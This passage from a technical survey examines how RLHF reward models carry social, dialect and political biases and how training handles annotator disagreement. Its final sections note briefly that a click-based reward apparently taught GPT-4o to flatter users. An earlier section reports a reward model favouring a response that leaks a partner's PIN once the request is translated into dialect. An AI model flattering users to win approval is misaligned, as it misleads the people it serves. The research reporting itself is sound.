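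If the policy and the reward model come from the same family, a shared leaning can compound. Suppose the reference policy answers "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" higher by 0.1. With beta at 0.05, the optimal policy answers "Freedom" $2 \times e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 15, times as often as "Love". The KL penalty does not correct this, because the reference policy already favours "Freedom". This is a drawback of the advice to build the reward model from the policy's own lineage.

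Reward models can also learn stylistic preferences from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour the phrasing of particular model families, which also supply most of the responses in widely used public preference datasets. A policy that writes like one of these families may then earn extra reward regardless of the quality of its answers.

### Comparing rewards with survey answers

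Several researchers have asked whose opinions a model matches by giving it survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues compared the probabilities that a language model gave to each answer with the shares of people who chose it. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, their measure is

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

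Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the idea to seven open reward models, using data gathered mostly in 2024. A reward model gives each answer a score instead of a probability, so Elle converted the scores with the softmax function:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{answer})}}{\sum_{\text{all answers}} e^{r}}$$

For PRISM, where the options have no natural order, Elle used a different distance between distributions. Alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver reward model to 0.93 for one built on Pythia 7B. On 493 OpinionQA questions, the ranking of demographic groups by alignment was similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. The reward models aligned best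 with Southerners with less formal education.

Elle also tried adding a description of a group to the prompt, or telling the reward model to answer as a member of that group. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the group better without the extra text.

The alignment figures require careful interpretation because softmax output depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four ordered answers.

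| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.84 |
| The same rewards, halved | 46% | 28% | 17% | 10% | 0.97 |
| Four equal rewards | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

Halving the rewards raises alignment from 0.84 to 0.97, but a developer could cancel the change by halving beta. A reward model that gives every answer the same score does almost as well as the model in the second row, which ranks all four answers correctly. The range from 0.73 to 0.93 may therefore partly reflect how spread out each model's scores are.

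Changing the scale does not change a reward model's own ranking of the answers, but the ordering of groups has another possible explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave US census questions to 43 language models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), and the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. With the order randomised, the models answered almost at random, so they seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. If reward models behave similarly, seven of them could agree on the ordering of groups without sharing any opinion. Elle tested different formats on only one question, where the ranking of the answers held up. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options shifted the average answers of models imitating liberals or conservatives by 0.13 to 0.22 on a scale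 from 0 to 1.

Survey answers also differ from the responses that training rewards. A policy answering a question about immigration writes several paragraphs, and its reward depends on tone, detail and accuracy as well as the position it takes. A high score for the bare option "A somewhat good thing" is therefore weak evidence of the reward a full answer would get. Elle trained no policies and names policy training as future work. A closer test would compare the scores of full answers that argue for different positions but match in length and quality.

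### Do better reward models have less social bias?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models and examined five strong reward models in detail. On the three tests with right answers, the five reward models scored 84 to 92% at picking safe responses over unsafe ones, 88 to 95% at picking actions that follow a social norm, and 70 to 75% on a set of ethical judgements.

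The other two tests measure bias. StereoSet offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a sentence, and WinoGender changes only the gender of a pronoun. In the table, 50% means no overall leaning.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Anti-stereotype scored higher | Female version scored higher than male |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.0 | 47% | 47% |
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 92.8 | 49% | 27% |
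| ArmoRM 8B | 90.5 | 46% | 51% |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 59% | 60% |
| Eurus 7B | 83.2 | 45% | 65% |

An overall figure near 50% can hide opposite leanings. Skywork scored the anti-stereotype higher in 57% of the comparisons about race and 60% of those about religion, but only 36% of those about gender. ArmoRM looks neutral on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes the most strongly of the five. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured anti-stereotypes.

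The researchers had RewardBench scores for 24 of the 27 models. These scores correlated with average accuracy on the tests with right answers (0.80), with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and with avoiding religious ones (0.52). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be chance. The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same family. The family a reward model was built from predicted its stereotypes better than its benchmark rank did, which fits the evidence on inheritance from pretraining.

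Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also end up preferring irrelevant text. Given a stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, InternLM2 scored the irrelevant one higher 56% of the time, but this fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. Rewording the prompt also raised INF-ORM's accuracy on one group of ethical questions from 42% to 69%. Some of the measured biases may therefore come from the test format, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test whether any of them affect a trained policy.

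### Dialect and language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and responses of 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American Language, then checked whether each reward model still ranked the preferred response first. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by up to seven. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

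Some of the errors were serious. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but when the request was translated, it gave the higher score to a response that supplied a PIN.

The researchers also compared the scores of the same text in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher when a program had done the translation. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Speakers who rated an earlier sample found the program's translations only moderately natural, so the reward models may have given them lower scores partly because they sounded odd. The human-written texts had no prompt, so their scores are harder to interpret too. The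 loss of accuracy is clearer evidence of a problem than the preference for mainstream English, although unnatural text could have contributed to both.

Preference data in languages other than English is scarce. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset contains no comparisons in these languages, and that they account for only 1% of comparisons in PRISM, compared with 66% in Community Alignment. The choice of language can also change which values the candidate responses express. The language models they studied leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. A developer who collects comparisons in English and translates them may therefore miss responses that the same model would have written in Hindi.

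### Whether the biases reach the trained policy

A biased reward model does not always produce a more biased policy. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's comparisons to train Llama 3 8B with three methods. For RLOO, the only one that needs a separate reward model, they used OffsetBias. In tests by Mire and colleagues, OffsetBias was five points less accurate on African American Language and favoured mainstream English even in human-written text.

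Barnhart and colleagues measured hidden bias by giving the policy a quotation in either the African American dialect or standard English, followed by "He is", and recording the probabilities of words for personality traits. Before training, the policy linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with the African American dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. This pattern remained after all three kinds of training, and changing the preference data or training for three passes made little difference. The policy's responses to explicit mentions of race changed more easily.

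The hidden bias therefore came mainly from pretraining, and preference training neither removed it nor made it much worse. But the test measures what the model associates with a speaker. A reward model's dialect bias might instead affect the quality or dialect of the policy's replies, which the researchers did not measure. The training comparisons also contained little that would reward or penalise a dialect.

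Some evidence suggests larger effects on opinions. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from before 2023. The base models best matched people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, a group much like the annotators described for InstructGPT. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even where people were divided. However, OpenAI had not published the data behind these models, and a feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models. The match with InstructGPT's annotators therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that they caused the shift.

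Zhang and colleagues' experiments show more directly that preference training can change a policy's values, provided the comparisons offer a clear contrast. A developer who suspects a bias can therefore check whether the policy's own responses vary in that respect. If they do, and the reward model consistently scores one kind higher, training is likely to make that kind more common.

### How large the differences between groups are

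On many questions, most people want the same thing from a chatbot. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had averages between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect the user's own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A reward model for coding or factual questions is therefore less likely to depend on who the annotators were than one for moral or political questions.

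In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003's alignment ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 across five political groups and from 0.69 to 0.71 across five income groups. For people earning under $30,000, alignment ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the nine models, so it varied more between models than between groups. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. These are averages over many topics, and the gaps on particular topics can be much wider. Democrats and Republicans matched each other on climate change about as well as the typical model matched the public.

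Individuals within a group often differ more than the averages of two groups do. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer response A to response B. Two people from the first group disagree 48% of the time, and two people from different groups disagree 50% of the time, so knowing someone's group hardly helps to predict their choice. In PRISM, individual differences in ratings persisted even when religious and non-religious people asked almost identical questions, such as whether God exists. Among the US participants, the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time it appeared.

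A small difference between groups can have a large effect after training. Suppose 55% of one group prefer response A to response B, and 55% of another group prefer B. A reward model trained on the first group's preferences scores A about 0.2 higher than B. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, then with InstructGPT's KL coefficient (beta) of 0.02, the optimal policy gives A about 23,000 times as often as B. If the second group had supplied the data, the policy would favour B by the same factor.

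Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation with their US sample. They let 100 randomly drawn people choose one chatbot for everyone, based on their average ratings. When all 100 were White, the chosen chatbot suited the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it suited non-White participants less well.

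## What to do when annotators disagree

Ordinary RLHF gives each response a single score even when annotators want different things, and training magnifies small differences between scores. Developers therefore have to decide how to handle the preferences that the scores don't favour.

### How a narrow majority becomes near unanimity

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy gives A $e^{0.405/\beta}$ times as often as B. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A if the developer does not rescale the rewards.

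| Annotators who prefer A | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Such amplification is desirable when the minority is wrong. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, a policy that gives that answer 99.97% of the time is better than one that copies their error rate. Amplification is undesirable when both responses are reasonable and 40% of users would have preferred the one the policy almost never gives.

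*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained policy almost ignores the minority even though the reward model represents the minority's preferences correctly. The paper also points out that, even at a beta of 1, the trained policy reproduces the annotators' split only if the reference policy gives A and B equally often. If the reference policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, the trained policy gives A only 14% of the time, although most annotators prefer A.

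In pairs of responses from two small language models, the reference policy usually put nearly all of a pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's predictions were more even. This comparison may exaggerate the problem because it uses the probabilities of exact wordings. A long answer has a tiny probability even if the model often expresses the same view in other words.

The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

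$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so a 60/40 split among annotators stays 60/40 in the policy's responses. But the bonus applies to every possible string, and most strings are nonsense. One model trained this way sometimes repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

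With Llama 2 7B, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's probabilities and the reward model's predicted preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy, a standard measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The tests compared the policy only with the reward model, so they do not show whether this version served people with minority preferences better.

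### What one reward learns from a mixed group

With more than two responses, a single reward may not favour the majority's choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on choices that depend on information the model isn't given, such as who the annotator was. They proved that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting score equal to a response's average win rate against the others.

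This follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose the data cover every pair equally. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the rewards predict, and the right side is the number in the data. The predicted number rises with $r_a$, so responses with higher average win rates get higher rewards. A real reward model only approximates this because its comparisons are sparse.

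Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If a third response is added to their example, with invented benefits for three groups of students, the Borda count gives a different result from both majority choice and average benefit.

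| Students | Essay tips | Overview of costs | Pell Grant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 35% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Average win rate | 55% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| Average benefit | 2.10 | 2.35 | 4.25 |

The essay tips beat each of the other responses by 55% to 45%, so they are the majority's choice. The grant details have the highest average benefit. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the overview highest, and 0.36 above the essay tips, because no group ranks it last. If the reference policy gives each response equally often and the KL coefficient (beta) is 0.05, the trained policy would give the overview 99.9% of the time.

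The choices do not record how much the grant details matter to the students who need them. If their benefit were 3 instead of 30, every choice would be the same, but the grant details would have the lowest average benefit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that no training method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. The Borda count ranks responses by average benefit when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response, but it ranks them wrongly when a few people have far more at stake. The danger of giving more weight to strong preferences is that the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

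Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, 55% of students like the essay tips. If some of them, making up 30% of all students, falsely said they preferred the grant details to the overview, the overview's average win rate would fall to 52.5% and the essay tips would come first.

The result also depends on which responses are in the data. Without the grant details, the essay tips would win. Adding near-copies of a response can also change the rewards, so Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a small test with language models as annotators, this made the rewards much less sensitive to near-copies.

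### Reward models of 2024 on disputed comparisons

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how reward models handle disagreements between annotators, using two public datasets with several labels per comparison. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then looked for the causes of a sample of these disagreements and found that some had more than one.

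| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Reward models favoured one response almost as firmly when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed. The average gap was 1.34 points when annotators strongly favoured opposite responses and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

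AI judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the comparisons where annotators agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. Replacing a scalar reward model with a judge that writes out its reasoning therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

In 2025, Kaufmann and colleagues made better use of the MultiPref labels on which annotators disagreed. But their gain was on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests for correct answers, so it does not show that the rewards suited people with different tastes.

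### Recruiting more widely

The most obvious remedy is to recruit annotators who resemble the users. This corrects errors that come from leaving people out, but a representative sample still contains majorities. In the admissions example, the low-income students are still outvoted even though the annotators match the students exactly.

A small group may need far more than its share of the labels to influence a single reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. The table shows the reward model's accuracy for each group as the mix of labels changed.

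| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |

Reducing the ratio of majority to minority data from 10:1 to 2:1 made little difference. Using equal amounts raised accuracy for the minority by more than 20 points and lowered it for the majority by six. Policies trained on the balanced data beat the starting model 52 to 54% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45 to 46% for those trained on the 10:1 mix. The win rate by the majority's standards changed by less than a point.

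Balancing the groups costs more if the smaller one is hard to recruit. It also gives each member of the smaller group extra influence, which the developer has to justify. Recruiting new annotators achieves little unless the responses differ in ways they care about, as the experiments with Community Alignment's more varied responses showed.

### Keeping every label

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and then keep only the majority's choice. Keeping all the labels preserves the size of the split and takes little extra work once they are collected. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training on all the labels mainly made reward models less confident on all comparisons. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability of the preferred response fell from 79% to 67% when annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% when they called it a tie. The gap between the reward model's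 scores for the two responses still identified disputes no better than chance.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper source of extra labels. They had Llama 3 70B judge each comparison ten times and used the split to set a margin $m$ in the reward model's loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The reward model therefore learns larger reward gaps between responses when more annotators agree.

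To test this method, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate how ten others would vote on 150 comparisons. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small, and ten samples from one language model are a poor substitute for ten people. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic votes could misrepresent some groups.

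### Predicting a range of rewards

Instead of one number, a reward model can predict an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ that reflects how much people differ. If the rewards of two responses vary independently and follow normal distributions, the probability that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns the developer that an average may hide a dispute. Training can also use a low quantile of the predicted rewards, which favours responses that few people would dislike.

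Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each response preferred the harmful one for 32.1% of jailbreaks when responses were ranked by their average score, but for only 13.4% when they were ranked by the 1% quantile. Both rankings were 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, two points below the ordinary model.

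Detecting disputes is harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model rates a random disputed comparison as more divisive than a random one that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 55% and picked the preferred response only 53% of the time. An improved version, which also learned from ties and the strength of preferences, scored 62% and picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model. On HelpSteer2, the best method scored 65%. These models can help choose which comparisons to send to more annotators, but are too unreliable to decide on their own which questions are contested.

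Caution can also mean missing large benefits. In the admissions example, every response's worst score is 1 or 2, so scoring by a low quantile would favour the overview and give no weight to the large benefit of the grant details.

### Raising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, without needing to know their age, nationality or politics. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. At each step of reinforcement learning, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

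In the experiments with GPT-4 as the annotators, the algorithm sorted every annotator into the correct group after four rounds. By each group's standards, the resulting policies had win rates against the starting model 0.8 to 8 points higher than policies trained with a single reward on balanced data. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance. The experiments also had just two groups with clearly different preferences, whereas real preferences overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues told the algorithm how many groups to look for, but a developer would have to choose that number.

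Learned rewards are hard to compare between groups because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards can change which group counts as the worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point and a scale for each group, and these choices partly determine which groups training helps. A small group with extreme demands could also limit how much training helps everyone else.

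Yuan and colleagues combine four specialised reward models, weighting each according to the behaviour being judged rather than the person judging it. They tested this system on simulated robots. The weighting can make a reward model more robust to conflicting labels, but the reward is still the same for everyone.

### Predicting one person's preferences

A personal reward model uses what is known about a user to predict which response that user would prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them.

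Gemini 3 Flash itself achieved the best result in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%, without any information about the user. Some of this success required no personal knowledge, since human raters also scored the preferred responses higher for general helpfulness, at an average of about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

Gemini's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the user's criteria, so the hard part is working out what the user wants. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training another model to first turn those questions into a list of likely criteria worked better, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without any history.

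The benchmark is a weak guide to how well a policy will perform. Across six reward models, its ranking correlated at 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with results after PPO. The reward model it ranked first was the best in both tests, but the one it ranked last came second in both. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, and the policy had only 0.5 billion parameters and was trained without a KL penalty. After PPO, two of the six policies were worse on average than the untrained model, so over-optimisation may have affected the ranking.

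Personal reward models also require developers to store and process people's histories, and a new user has none. Asking the user is often simpler. The admissions chatbot could ask about family income before answering, and the reward model's input would then include the fact that explains the disagreement.

### Publicly set rules

On some questions, a shared rule may be better than an average of preferences. A panel of citizens could decide, for example, that a chatbot should describe the main positions on abortion without recommending one. Annotators would then judge whether a response follows the rule, whatever their own views.

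Padmakumar and colleagues mention deliberation among stakeholders and written constitutions as alternatives to learning from preferences, but they test neither. A written rule makes the decision visible and open to challenge, but it takes time to agree on, and people can disagree about who should take part or what the rule means in a particular case. A company can also write and publish its own constitution without involving the public.

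The reward has to match the rule for how the model should handle ambiguous requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an ambiguous request, but only 6.9 to responses that asked what the user meant. If the rule is to ask first, training on that judge's scores would discourage the model from following it.

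### Objections to treating disagreement as legitimate

Personalisation could make chatbots more flattering and divide their users. A reward based on one person's approval may teach the policy to agree with that person, as a reward based on users' clicks seems to have taught GPT-4o to agree with its users. Two people with opposed politics could also receive different accounts of the same facts. Personalising only length, format and technical level, while using a shared reward for accuracy and safety, would partly address these problems. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are about such matters of style, so much of the benefit of personalisation would remain. The separation is imperfect, because a warmer tone can also be flattery.

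Demographic labels are crude, since people in the same group often disagree. Grouping annotators by their choices avoids assuming that everyone of a given age or nationality thinks alike. But the resulting groups may differ only in how much they like bullet points, so the developer still needs demographic information to check whether the policy serves some people badly.

Some disagreement is error. Errors in a response played a part in 14 to 24% of the disputes that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, and preserving a mistaken minority view would make the policy worse. Developers can check facts, and they can find careless annotators by giving them the same comparison twice. Disagreement also has other causes, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as noise.

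### Choosing by type of question

Since disagreement has different causes, one model may need several of these remedies.

| Type of question | Usual cause of disagreement | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, mathematics and code | Missed errors | Check the answer, or use the majority of competent annotators |
| Style and creative writing | Taste | Follow the user's stated preferences, or keep several styles likely |
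| Ambiguous requests | Different readings | Reward a clarifying question or an answer that covers the main readings |
| Personal advice | Different needs | Ask about the relevant circumstances and track the worst-served group |
| Moral and political disputes | Different values | Set a public rule and judge responses against it |
| Dangerous requests | Different tolerance for risk | Apply a shared safety rule and use a cautious reward |

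A language model can sort most prompts into these types, but people should check a sample, especially of prompts that could belong to more than one type. For example, a question about vaccines may involve facts, personal circumstances and a political dispute. The factual part should have the same reward for everyone, while the advice can depend on the user's health.

For prompts where the table suggests that the model should remain likely to produce several styles, the developer can treat all responses above a quality threshold as equally good, or use a higher beta. A higher beta preserves more of the minority's preferences but also more of the reference policy's faults. After training, it is therefore worth sampling many responses to the same prompt and asking people from each group whether the kind they prefer still appears.
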